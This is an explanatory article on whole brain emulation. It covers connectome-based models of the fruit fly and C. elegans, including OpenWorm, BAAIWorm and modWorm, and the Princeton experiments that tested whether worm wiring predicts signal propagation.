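# What connectome simulations show about whether a brain can be emulated, and what research must come first

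## What is brain emulation, and what does a wiring diagram leave out?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves essentially like the original. No one has done this for any animal, not even the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, although biologists published a map of its roughly 300 nerve cells in 1986. Complete wiring maps now exist for several small animals, and several groups have built running models from them. Comparing these models with the living animals provides evidence about how much of a brain's function follows from its wiring.

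### Neurons, synapses and connectomes

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, divides a typical neuron into dendrites, the branching fibres that collect signals from other neurons; the soma, or cell body, which combines those signals; and the axon, the fibre that carries the output onward. At rest, the inside of the cell has a voltage of about −65 millivolts relative to its surroundings. Incoming signals push this voltage, the membrane potential, up or down. If it rises past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds and travels along the axon. A neuron's spikes look alike, so the information lies in their number and timing.

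An axon meets the next neuron at a synapse. At a chemical synapse, a tiny gap separates the two cells. When a spike arrives, the first cell releases a neurotransmitter into the gap. The neurotransmitter binds to receptors on the second cell, and channels open, letting in ions that change the cell's voltage. Excitatory synapses raise that voltage and inhibitory ones lower it. Some neurons also connect through gap junctions, proteins that join two cells electrically. One excitatory spike raises the voltage by about a millivolt, and Gerstner and colleagues estimate that 20 to 50 must arrive close together in time before a typical neuron fires.

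A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopy, which is sharp enough to show single synapses. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Technicians preserve the brain's structure with chemicals, remove the brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice. Software aligns the images and traces the outline of each cell from one slice to the next. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading.

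Researchers had no such software for the worm, so they traced its neurons with felt-tip pens on printed images (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026, *Connectomes*). Automation has greatly reduced the labour per neuron. Even so, proofreading the wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, took 33 person-years (Dorkenwald et al., 2024, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*). The result is, in effect, a very long table of how many synapses each neuron makes onto each of the others, in one animal at one moment.

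### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that followed a workshop in Oxford, drew the distinction on which the field still relies. A simulation matches a system's outward results. An emulation matches them too, and does so by reproducing the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some chosen level of detail. A footnote makes this exact. Suppose a brain has a state x, which changes from moment to moment by a rule f under inputs I, and an output O that depends on the state through a function g:

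x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own state and rules F and G simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that no model of a brain is likely to meet the strict version, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until the two systems diverge. They suggest a softer standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

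Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the author's style and opinions, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Good performance in situations a model was tuned for is therefore weak evidence of emulation, and tests are more informative when they use situations it wasn't tuned for.

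Zanichelli and colleagues also set a floor, which they call a minimal brain emulation. On the report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, they list five requirements. The model must

- include approximately all of the brain's neurons,
- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses,
- represent the diversity of cell types,
- use at least point neurons, simplified model neurons with no spatial extent,
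- and run at the timescale of spikes.

A model that meets all five requirements is a candidate emulation, but how faithful it is remains a separate, quantitative question. The requirements are also fairly lenient. A model doesn't have to learn or include the slower chemical signals that alter how circuits respond, although the paper grades existing models on both.

### The premise of the 2008 roadmap

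Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that people could emulate a brain by understanding a good deal about its parts and little about the whole. The builders would need a database of all the necessary low-level facts about the brain, and the local update rules that determine how each part changes from one moment to the next. They would not need to know why a patch of cortex is organised as it is, or how the whole brain produces intelligence. For instance, if coherent rhythms across many neurons turn out to matter for thought, a correct model of the neurons would generate those rhythms even if its builders didn't know what they were for.

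Sandberg and Bostrom write that emulation is impossible without some functional understanding, because researchers have to recognise which data are relevant and test whether a model works. They assume that scientists can understand the components well enough to simulate them accurately. They also assume scale separation, which means that below some level of detail, finer events make no functional difference, just as a programmer can ignore the electric currents inside a chip. They do not claim to know where that level lies. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants placed it between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules. Two thought that the states and locations of protein complexes might be necessary, at least at first.

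Even on this fairly undemanding premise, a connectome is only part of the database, and it contains no update rules at all.

### One neuron, worked through

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is among the simplest update rules in use. *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of the textbook by Gerstner and colleagues, derives it from elementary circuit theory. The cell membrane stores charge like a capacitor of capacity C and leaks it through a resistance R. An input current I therefore divides into a part that leaks away and a part that charges the membrane:

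I(t) = (u − u_rest)/R + C · du/dt

Here u is the membrane potential and u_rest its resting value. Multiplying by R, and writing τ for the product RC, gives the standard form:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t)

The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second pushes it away. Without input, any displacement from rest shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size in each interval of length τ, the time constant. When u reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage, but it does not describe the spike's shape.

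Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, applied this rule to 127,400 neurons of the adult fly brain. They replaced R · I with a quantity g, measured in millivolts. Each incoming spike changes g by w, and g then decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The value of w is the number of synapses between the two neurons multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, with a minus sign if the sending neuron is inhibitory. Every neuron rests at −52 millivolts, fires at −45 millivolts, and has a membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds.

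Suppose that neuron A makes 100 excitatory synapses onto neuron B, which is at rest. One spike from A raises g by 27.5 millivolts. B's voltage rises by much less, because g has mostly decayed before the slower membrane can follow. Solving the two equations, with t in milliseconds from the moment g jumps, gives

v(t) − V_rest = (w/3) · (e^(−t/20) − e^(−t/5))

This peaks after about 9 milliseconds at 0.157w, or 4.3 millivolts. B needs 7 millivolts to fire, so it does not fire. If a second neuron with the same number of synapses onto B fires at the same instant, the two effects add up to 8.7 millivolts and B fires. A single spike can make B fire only if it comes from a neuron with at least 162 synapses onto B.

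Even with the wiring unchanged, B's response depends on the other numbers. If each synapse is 30 per cent weaker, the two simultaneous spikes raise B's voltage by only 6.1 millivolts, and it never fires. With the original strength but a membrane time constant of 10 milliseconds, which the textbook gives as typical, the 162 synapses become 102. A whole network can be less sensitive to such changes than one cell near its threshold. When Shiu and colleagues made the same 30 per cent cut throughout their model, and raised the sensory input to compensate, about 90 per cent of its predictions stayed the same. The fly model still needed values for these numbers, and most of them did not come from the connectome.

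| Quantity | Value in the fly model | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Separate for each pair | Connectome |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Plus or minus, one sign per neuron | Software predictions of its transmitter, plus assumptions about what each transmitter does |
| Strength per synapse | 0.275 mV everywhere | Fitted |
| Resting voltage and threshold | −52 mV and −45 mV for all neurons | Earlier fly studies |
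| Membrane time constant | 20 ms for all neurons | Earlier fly studies |
| Synaptic decay, transmission delay, pause after a spike | 5 ms, 1.8 ms, 2.2 ms | Earlier studies |
| Firing without input | None | Assumed |
| Gap junctions, neuropeptides, neuromodulation | Absent | Left out |

The second row is less certain than it looks. Glutamate, one of the fly's main transmitters, can excite or inhibit depending on the receptor, but Shiu and colleagues treated it as inhibitory throughout. They fitted the strength per synapse so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron for the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube, at roughly 80 per cent of its maximum. They based that target on earlier experiments on feeding in living flies. *From perception to valence* (2025), a study of sweet taste in flies, reused the model and adjusted only the strength per synapse to vary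 how far activity spread through the same connectome.

Two things a wiring diagram leaves out, neuromodulation and plasticity, matter for almost everything that follows. Neuromodulation is chemical signalling that changes how neurons and synapses respond, often across a whole circuit. In flies it helps to regulate feeding, aggression and sleep. Some of these chemicals travel outside synapses and act on neurons elsewhere (extrasynaptic signalling), by routes that a wiring map does not show. Plasticity is lasting change in synapses and neurons, and it is the basis of learning. A connectome records where the synapses were when the animal died, which is not enough to infer the rule by which they would have changed next. Kyllmann and Keesey, who are enthusiastic about connectomes, say that wiring also cannot specify membrane excitability or the behavioural context of a circuit. They regard the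 maps as necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system.

### Three claims about what is enough

Structural sufficiency is the claim that a map of a brain's structure is enough to build an emulation, without recordings of the living brain's activity. People who hold this view can mean different things by "structure".

The boldest version is that the connectome is enough even if every neuron follows the same rule with the same constants. The fly model comes close to testing this. Its makers make the weaker claim that connectivity and transmitter identity can describe how a sensation leads to a movement, "at least at a coarse level". However good its outputs are, a model whose neurons differ only in their wiring and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons also hardly meets the definition of a minimal brain emulation, which has to represent different cell types.

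A more cautious version adds molecular detail to the wiring. A neuron's ion channels govern how readily it fires, and the receptors at a synapse help to set its strength. Both are present in the tissue, so a scan that labelled them might supply the numbers that Shiu and colleagues had to borrow or fit. Electron microscopy shows very little of this. Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses, can preserve labels for particular proteins. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, in an excerpt in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, grants that in principle every neuron is unique because of its particular ion channels. He hopes that neurons of the same type behave alike, so that measurements on a few could stand for the rest. It is unclear how many kinds of molecule matter. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional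 Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe the state of a brain in terms of ion concentrations, receptor densities and patterns of phosphorylation, the small chemical tags that switch proteins between states. Researchers would also have to work out how to convert a count of channels into a threshold or a time constant.

Others argue that researchers also need to record from living brains and intervene in them. The most common way to record many neurons at once is calcium imaging. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so researchers give neurons a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and they film the glow. The signal is slow, and in many neurons it blurs individual spikes together.

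Even when the connectome is known, recording activity is not enough to establish which neurons drive which. If two connected neurons are always active together, the first may be driving the second, or a third may be driving both. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that many different sets of parameters can fit the same observed activity. In a perturbation experiment, researchers rule out some of these sets by activating or silencing chosen neurons and measuring what changes elsewhere. The main tool for this is optogenetics, which adds genes for light-sensitive proteins to neurons so that a pulse of light can switch them on or off within milliseconds.

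This last claim has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, researchers must record from and perturb the very brain they intend to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible, so if the strong reading is right, prospects for emulating a particular person are poor. On the weak reading, researchers need living brains to learn how structure determines function, but those brains can belong to other animals. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this approach, in which researchers would collect activity, wiring and ideally molecular data from the same individual worm, fish or fly. They would use these aligned datasets to learn how structure determines activity, then apply what they had learned to scans of larger brains. With the rules learned from living animals, a molecularly detailed scan might then be enough to emulate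 a human brain.

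## Why has the nematode not been emulated, though its wiring is known?

The adult hermaphrodite of *C. elegans*, the form that most laboratories study, has 302 neurons. Computers have been able to run a network of that size since the worm's connectome was first mapped. Several groups have tried to build a working model of the worm from this wiring map, but each had to find, borrow or invent values that the connectome does not contain.

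The nematode's wiring is not fully known, and it differs between individuals. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the 1986 map combines pieces of five worms, including a larva and a male. Later maps of single animals show that two hermaphrodites of the same age share most of the contacts between neurons, but as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections can differ. The maps often miss some gap junctions, which are hard to see in the images.

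### Early models of crawling and touch

According to a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk by a researcher who works on simulating the worm, the attempts date back to 1991, when Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a biophysical model of its crawling. In the late 1990s, a team at the University of Oregon and another in Japan published plans for larger models that would use the connectome, but neither team carried out its plan. Jeff Kaufman's 2011 survey on the forum LessWrong lists smaller models that were built, including artificial neural networks from Oregon that steered by chemical gradients and one from Rome that modeled the worm's touch circuit.

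The Virtual C. elegans project at Hiroshima University got further. Its papers from around 2005 described a simulated worm that responded to virtual pokes on the head. The team took the wiring of the motor circuits from the connectome, but nobody had measured the strengths of the connections. Kaufman explains in *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014) that the team chose the strengths with a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets of values, keeps those that produce the most worm-like behaviour, varies them, and repeats. The result showed that the circuit could produce the response with some set of strengths, but not that a living worm uses those strengths.

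Models fitted in this way can also be fragile. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (Kim, Florman and colleagues, 2025) reviews one whose motor neurons were on-off switches attached to a body of jointed rods. It crawled forwards, but the crawling became unstable when modellers replaced the switches with more realistic neurons. Other groups simulated nearly the whole nervous system without muscles or a body. A steady stimulus to a few touch neurons set off rhythmic activity, but these simulations could not show whether the rhythm would have moved a worm.

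### OpenWorm

In January 2010 the engineer Giovanni Idili announced on Twitter that his new year's resolution was to simulate the whole worm brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student in San Diego, saw the post, and by early 2011 they had assembled a team of volunteers. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The team chose a modular design so that contributors could replace one part of the model without rebuilding the others.

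*OpenWorm* (Sarma, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes how the parts of the simulation fitted together after seven years. A program called c302 modelled the neurons and muscles, and another, Sibernetic, modelled the body and surrounding fluid as particles. The modellers set the neurons' activity by hand, and c302 used it to calculate the muscles' electrical response and the rise in calcium inside them. Sibernetic turned the calcium into contraction and calculated how the body bent. The neurons received no sensory feedback from the body.

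The simulation used real connectome data, but much of its physiology was not based on measurements from the worm. Researchers usually measure a neuron's electrical properties by patch clamping, in which they seal a fine glass electrode onto the cell. Sarma and colleagues found patch-clamp recordings for only a small minority of the worm's ion channels and planned to model the rest on related channels in other species. The simulated body moved, but people had supplied the neural activity, so the movement is hardly evidence that the connectome would have generated that activity. Sarma and colleagues called the level of detail "inadequate for biological research". Larson told CNN in 2015 that the project was 20 to 30 per cent of the way to where it needed to be, according to *No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* (2021), another LessWrong post.

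### Nemaload and the 2020 forecast

David Dalrymple, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought anatomy was the wrong place to start. In a comment under Kaufman's survey, he compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with every component symbol erased and only the wires left. For his project, Nemaload, he planned to use optogenetics on living worms. An automated system would perturb single neurons thousands of times and record the effect on the rest of the network, and a statistical model would choose the next perturbation each time.

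In the same discussion, Larson argued for the opposite order, building a simulation first. He said that a simulation can include placeholders for quantities nobody has measured yet, and that building one would show experimenters which gaps to fill.

Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years. When another reader asked for numbers, he gave a 76 per cent probability that a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system would exist by June 2014, and 99.8 per cent by January 2020. He divided the remaining 0.2 per cent between an event that disrupted neuroscience (0.04 percentage points) and the problem being too hard to solve in eight years (0.16 points). He accepted that he was probably committing the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, but he kept the figures.

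Dalrymple left the project in 2012, and it never produced a simulation. Nobody else had produced one by either date. According to the 2021 post, he later wrote that he would not have had to cancel the project if he had started with a million dollars.

### BAAIWorm, step by step

The most detailed attempt so far is BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's group at the National Biomedical Imaging Center in China published in December 2024. In *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, the center describes it as a simulation of all 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues, who examine the model part by part, count 136 and list expansion to the full network as work still to do. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, likewise call it a model of a sensorimotor circuit. The 136 neurons are about 45 per cent of the nervous system,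 well short of the "approximately all" that a minimal brain emulation requires.

**Neurons.** BAAIWorm divides each neuron into compartments less than 2 micrometres long, so that the voltage can differ from one end of the cell to the other. In models of this kind, the voltage V of compartment i follows an equation similar to that of the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, but with more terms:

C · dV_i/dt = Σ_k g_k · (E_k − V_i) + Σ_j (V_j − V_i)/R_ij + I_i(t)

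The first sum runs over the types of ion channel, of which BAAIWorm has 14. Each type pulls the voltage towards a level E_k with a strength g_k that can depend on the voltage. The second sum is the current from neighbouring compartments j, and I_i is the input from other neurons. The equation needs no threshold or reset, which suits cells whose voltage rises and falls smoothly.

A simulation needs channel strengths for every neuron. Ma's group checked its single-neuron models against patch-clamp recordings from five neurons, chosen to represent sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons. It assigned parameters to the other 131 neurons according to their functional group. OpenWorm's developers object that two neurons in the same group may contain different channels, and they intend to use measurements of gene activity to assign channels instead.

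The connectome showed which neurons connect. The group set the strengths and delays of those connections with an optimisation program, which adjusted them until the network's activity resembled calcium recordings from real worms. The target was a correlation matrix, a table showing how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The fitted network had a mean squared error of 0.076, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of about 0.28, so its correlation for a typical pair still differed noticeably from the recorded one.

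Even a perfect match would not determine the synapse strengths, because correlated activity does not show which neuron drives which. The group also did not strictly constrain each synapse to the transmitter that the real neuron releases, so a fitted synapse may have effects that the real one could not.

BAAIWorm models the worm's body as a mesh of 3,341 tetrahedra with 96 muscles in four rows of 24. A real worm has 95 muscles, and the extra one makes the rows equal. BAAIWorm applies thrust and drag to the body's surface instead of simulating the fluid around it. This simplification lets the whole simulation run in real time at 30 frames a second.

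The worm swims in a virtual space where the concentration of food varies from place to place. The concentration at its position drives the sensory neurons, the network drives the muscles, and the muscles move the body to a place with a different concentration. OpenWorm's 2018 model had no such feedback loop.

With these parts in place, the simulated worm zigzags towards the food. *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of models that join brains to bodies, describes the movement as consistent with what experimenters observe. Ma's group then removed the synapses, the gap junctions or the neurons' branches from the model. Each removal changed activity across the network and made the worm swim forwards less well. This confirms that the behaviour depends on the network and does not come from the body alone. It is weaker evidence that the worm's particular wiring matters, because almost any network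 will perform worse after losing connections it was tuned with. A harder test would be to shuffle the connections, fit the shuffled network to the same recordings, and see whether the worm swims as well.

A living worm does much more than swim towards food. When food disappears, it first searches nearby, turning sharply, and then ranges more widely. It seeks a preferred temperature, sleeps while it moults, and learns to approach smells that have accompanied food and avoid those that have accompanied harm. BAAIWorm does none of these things, and its connections do not change with experience.

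### Models of 2025 and 2026

Kim and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach with their model, modWorm. It includes 279 neurons, and most of those left out belong to the feeding organ. Its basic version doesn't fit neurons or synapses individually. Each connection's strength is its number of synapses in the connectome multiplied by a constant for that type of connection. The neurons are much simpler than BAAIWorm's, and the body is a flexible rod that moves in two dimensions.

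In one test, Kim and colleagues applied a force that travelled along the simulated body as a wave. With the body alone, the postures differed from those of real worms by about 20 per cent, whatever the timing of the wave. They then calculated the neural activity that the force would evoke, ran the nervous system forward from that activity, and used its output to move the body. The error fell to 4.6 per cent for forward crawling and 3.6 per cent for backward crawling, within the range of living worms, but only when each wave lasted about two seconds. Nobody had tuned the synapses to make the worm crawl, so this is better evidence for the wiring than a fitted model would be, although the wave was applied from outside and not generated by the nervous system.

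The model also crawled forwards or backwards when Kim and colleagues injected a constant current into neurons that biologists already associated with those movements, and it turned or backed away when they added a second stimulus at the right moment. They describe the match with natural behaviour as qualitative. The modellers choose which neurons to stimulate and when, whereas in a living worm this depends on what it senses and the state it is in. Kim and colleagues also count more than 50,000 possible versions of such a model, made by combining reasonable choices about neurons, synapses, muscles and body, and nobody has tested more than a few of them.

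The OpenWorm project is still active. Its February 2026 roadmap describes a working simulation with 302 identical neurons, 95 muscles and about 100,000 particles (OpenWorm, 2026). The neurons have four types of ion channel, modelled on recordings of muscle, and do not yet receive signals from the body. The standard run covers 15 milliseconds, less than a hundredth of the two-second wave in modWorm. OpenWorm reports that speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15 per cent of those of real worms, but also lists the software for that comparison as broken, so the figure may be unreliable. The developers aimed to replace the identical neurons with 128 distinct classes by September 2026, and to add touch feedback and neuropeptides by December.

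Other recent work deals with parts of the problem. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers only the premotor neurons, the interneurons mainly responsible for choosing between common movements. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) moves small worm circuits onto a chip designed to imitate neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe a project that ignored the wiring and trained artificial neural networks on calcium recordings from 284 worms. The best of these networks could predict neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, but they have no body and produce no behaviour. *On collective behavior in C. elegans* (2025), a review, mentions networks tested on data generated by c302, OpenWorm's simulator, so a good score there shows that a network matches the simulator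 but not that it matches a real worm.

### Why progress has been slow

The best-supported explanation is a lack of physiological data, because every project had to work around it. The Hiroshima team used a genetic algorithm, OpenWorm borrowed ion channels from muscle and other species, and Ma's group used data from five neurons and an optimiser. The data are hard to get. Patch clamping requires dissecting an immobilised worm and is feasible for about three neurons at once. Calcium imaging covers far more cells, but one of the largest data sets records about 150 neurons in the head, less than twice a second, in roughly 60 worms. No published recording covers 90 per cent of the nervous system. The worm also makes more than 300 neuropeptides, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation that included any of them.

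OpenWorm built its framework, and fifteen years later the neurons inside it are still identical, which suggests that Dalrymple was right to disagree with Larson about the bottleneck. But Larson's framework was useful to others, because BAAIWorm took its cell shapes, synapse models and three-dimensional body from OpenWorm.

Funding and staffing were thin. OpenWorm had more than 90 contributors in 16 countries but no central source of money, and Nemaload stopped for lack of a sum that is small for laboratory science. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. They add that no single laboratory has all the skills needed to build a complete worm model, and that existing grants tend to go to narrow questions. More money would probably have helped, but it is hard to say by how much. Dalrymple's million dollars would have arrived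 before anyone had the indicators and microscopes to record most of a worm's brain well. According to the Asterisk essay, the Human Brain Project received about a billion euros from the European Union to simulate the human brain and still did not meet its goals.

Some people attribute the delay to peculiarities of the worm. Most of its neurons send graded signals, in which the output varies smoothly with the voltage, instead of firing spikes. OpenWorm, modWorm and BAAIWorm can all represent graded signals, but the voltage changes are often too small for today's voltage-sensitive dyes and proteins to pick up clearly. The worm also relies heavily on extrasynaptic signalling, and its brain deforms as it moves, which makes it difficult to follow one neuron from frame to frame. Its 302 neurons fall into 128 classes, typically with only two or three cells each, so an error in one cell has little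 chance of averaging out, whereas it might in a brain with thousands of similar cells. If these peculiarities explain the delay, neither failure nor success in emulating the worm is a good guide to flies and mice.

The definition of success has also been unclear. OpenWorm's *Neural Circuit Architecture and Multi-Level Framework* (2026) sets the standard at crawling within 15 per cent of real measurements. Dalrymple declined to write a formal test and said he would know he had finished when the result felt satisfying. The standard in the Asterisk essay is a simulated worm that behaves on simulated agar as a real one would, reacts in the same way to a poke or a light, and does not build up errors over time.

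Kaufman's test is stricter, and closer to what emulation means. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a stimulus in one way and a second group to respond in the opposite way, then scan and simulate both groups. If each simulated worm responds as its original did, the scan has captured something that the individual learned. Kaufman would also want the simulated worms to be able to learn in the same way. A model built from a standard connectome with fitted connection strengths cannot pass, however well it crawls, because it does not model any particular worm.

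People disagree about how far the field has come partly because its goals are vague. But the stricter standards have been public for years, and vague goals don't explain why no model meets them.

### Does past failure show that the problem is hard?

In 2011 Kaufman used the worm's history to estimate how long it would take to emulate a human brain. He assumed that the worm would take ten more years, making 35 in all, that a human would require about 100 times as much discovery, and that early success would attract ten times as many people. That gives 35 × 100 ÷ 10, or 350 years, with what he called very wide error bars. A reader replied that the same reasoning would have failed for the Human Genome Project, where most of the real work went into developing methods and early progress was a bad guide to the later pace.

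The Asterisk essay similarly argues that the Hiroshima team, the early OpenWorm volunteers and Dalrymple failed to emulate the worm because the instruments of their time were inadequate. Researchers first used optogenetics in worms in 2005, but the calcium indicators that became standard date from 2013 to 2015, and fast three-dimensional microscopes suited to living neurons from 2014 and 2015. A colour-coding method for identifying individual neurons followed in 2021, and a strain of worm in which researchers can both stimulate and record the neurons in 2023.

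This argument seems right for the period before about 2015. It is less convincing for the decade since, when the tools improved a great deal and the models much less, although some of the most useful tools are only a few years old. It also does not show that the new tools are sufficient. Even the essay's optimistic author concedes that they may not account for extrasynaptic signalling, the effects of each neuron's shape, or changes over the worm's life.

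In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, MIT doctoral student Davy Deng takes the failure to emulate the worm as a sign that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain. He may well be right, but failed models are only indirect evidence. A simulated worm can crawl badly because its muscles or the surrounding fluid are modeled incorrectly, and a model fitted to reproduce crawling can succeed even if its synapses are wrong. A more direct test is to stimulate neurons one at a time in living worms and compare the responses with predictions from the wiring diagram, as one laboratory did on a large scale in 2023.

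## Does the worm's wiring predict how signals travel through it?

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), from Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton University, is the most direct test yet, in any animal, of whether a connectome predicts how signals spread. The laboratory activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded which other neurons responded. A model built from the connectome predicted the responses badly. A year later the same laboratory fitted a new model to these recordings, allowing connections only where the worm has synapses, and that model did well. Whether the wiring predicts how signals travel therefore depends on where a model gets the numbers that the connectome doesn't supply.

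### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Earlier studies compared the worm's wiring with its spontaneous activity. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, researchers compared whole-brain recordings with the connectome in 2021 and found no correlation, which some of their colleagues could not believe. But spontaneous recordings cover only the neurons that happen to be active and don't show which neuron drives which.

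Randi and colleagues bred worms in which every neuron carried a light-sensitive protein system, a calcium indicator and coloured labels that identify the cell. They kept each worm awake but immobilised under a microscope that scanned its head twice a second. Every 30 seconds, a laser spot the size of one neuron activated another cell, usually chosen at random. The pulses lasted half a second or less and raised calcium about as much as a natural odour does. The team recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each. The recordings cover 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of those possible. Each of these pairs appears between 1 and 59 times.

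To decide whether a neuron had responded, the team compared its activity after a stimulus with its activity in recordings without any stimulation, and corrected for the large number of pairs tested. By this standard 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, were "functionally connected". A separate test identified pairs that reliably showed no response. Many pairs passed neither test, so the 6 per cent is a lower bound. About 11 per cent of the functional connections were inhibitory. That is probably an underestimate too, because a neuron that is already silent cannot show a drop in activity.

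A functional connection from A to B means only that a signal got from A to B. The signal may have crossed a single synapse, passed through several neurons in between, or travelled outside synapses.

The added genes harm the worms, and this strain crawled at about 0.02 millimetres a second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. The same neuron might also respond to one stimulation and not the next, and the sign of its response sometimes changed.

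### Predicting the responses from anatomy

Neurons that shared a synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons that didn't, and the likelihood fell with the length of the shortest wired path between them, which averaged 2.1 steps. Yet a large fraction of pairs with a direct synapse reliably showed no response. This may be partly because Randi and colleagues counted a pair as wired if even one of four mapped worms had a single synapse between the two neurons.

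Synapse counts describe only direct links, whereas a stimulus spreads along every route at once. To get a fair prediction from anatomy, the team therefore had to simulate the whole network. Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, use a model of the same general type, in which the voltage V of neuron i follows this equation (leaving out a noise term):

C · dV_i/dt = −g_l(V_i − V_cell) − g_e Σ_j G_ji(V_i − V_j) − g_c Σ_j S_ji s_j(V_i − E_j) + I_i

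The first term is the same leak towards rest as in the fly model. The second is the current through gap junctions, and the third is the current through chemical synapses, where s_j runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly neuron j is transmitting. E_j takes one value if neuron j excites its partners and another if it inhibits them, and I_i is injected current. The tables G and S come from the connectome and list how many gap junctions and chemical synapses, respectively, join each pair of neurons. The constants C, g_l, g_e and g_c are the same for every neuron, although the real cells may differ.

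The signs are also partly guesswork. Sar and colleagues followed a common convention in which 26 neurons that release the transmitter GABA inhibit their partners and all the others excite them. Randi and colleagues estimated signs from gene expression, which is a better method but can still give the wrong sign. For example, the sensory neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases neuropeptides.

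For each prediction, the Princeton team injected current into one simulated neuron and noted the peak voltage change in each of the others. Pairs with large predicted responses did tend to have larger measured ones. But the team also measured strong responses in pairs for which the model predicted almost none, and the overall fit was very poor. They scored it with the coefficient R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − mean)²

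R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that assigns every pair the same average response. Because the simulation produces voltages and the microscope measures fluorescence, the team rescaled the predictions by the best-fitting factor before scoring them. R² was still below zero, so predicting the average response for every pair would have produced smaller errors than simulating the connectome.

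The wiring may have predicted signals poorly because the connections were given the wrong strengths and signs. Randi and colleagues tested this by keeping the wiring and fitting the strengths and signs to the measured responses. Agreement improved but remained poor. This is weaker evidence against the wiring than it appears, because the fit relied on simplifying assumptions, and the laboratory's later model suggests that these caused much of the remaining mismatch.

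Some of the mismatch may also come from comparing different animals. The responses are averages over 113 worms, the wiring comes from four others, and individual worms differ in many of their synapses. Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, argue that modeling the whole worm would require doing several kinds of experiment on the same animal and repeating them all in many animals.

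### Neuropeptides and signalling outside synapses

Much of the worm's extrasynaptic signalling uses neuropeptides and monoamines, which neurons release from small packets called dense-core vesicles and which then diffuse through the tissue. To find out how much this signalling contributes, Randi and colleagues deleted most of *unc-31*, a gene for a protein that these vesicles need to release their contents, and repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms. The deletion should leave signalling at ordinary synapses intact.

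The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections. The clearest case is RID, a neuron with few and weak outgoing synapses. In normal worms, stimulating RID produced strong responses in the neurons URX, ADL and AWB, although the anatomical model predicted none. The shortest wired paths from RID to these neurons take two or three steps, and all of them rely on single synapses that appear in only one of the four mapped worms. In the mutants, the responses shrank or vanished. All three neurons make receptors for peptides that RID releases.

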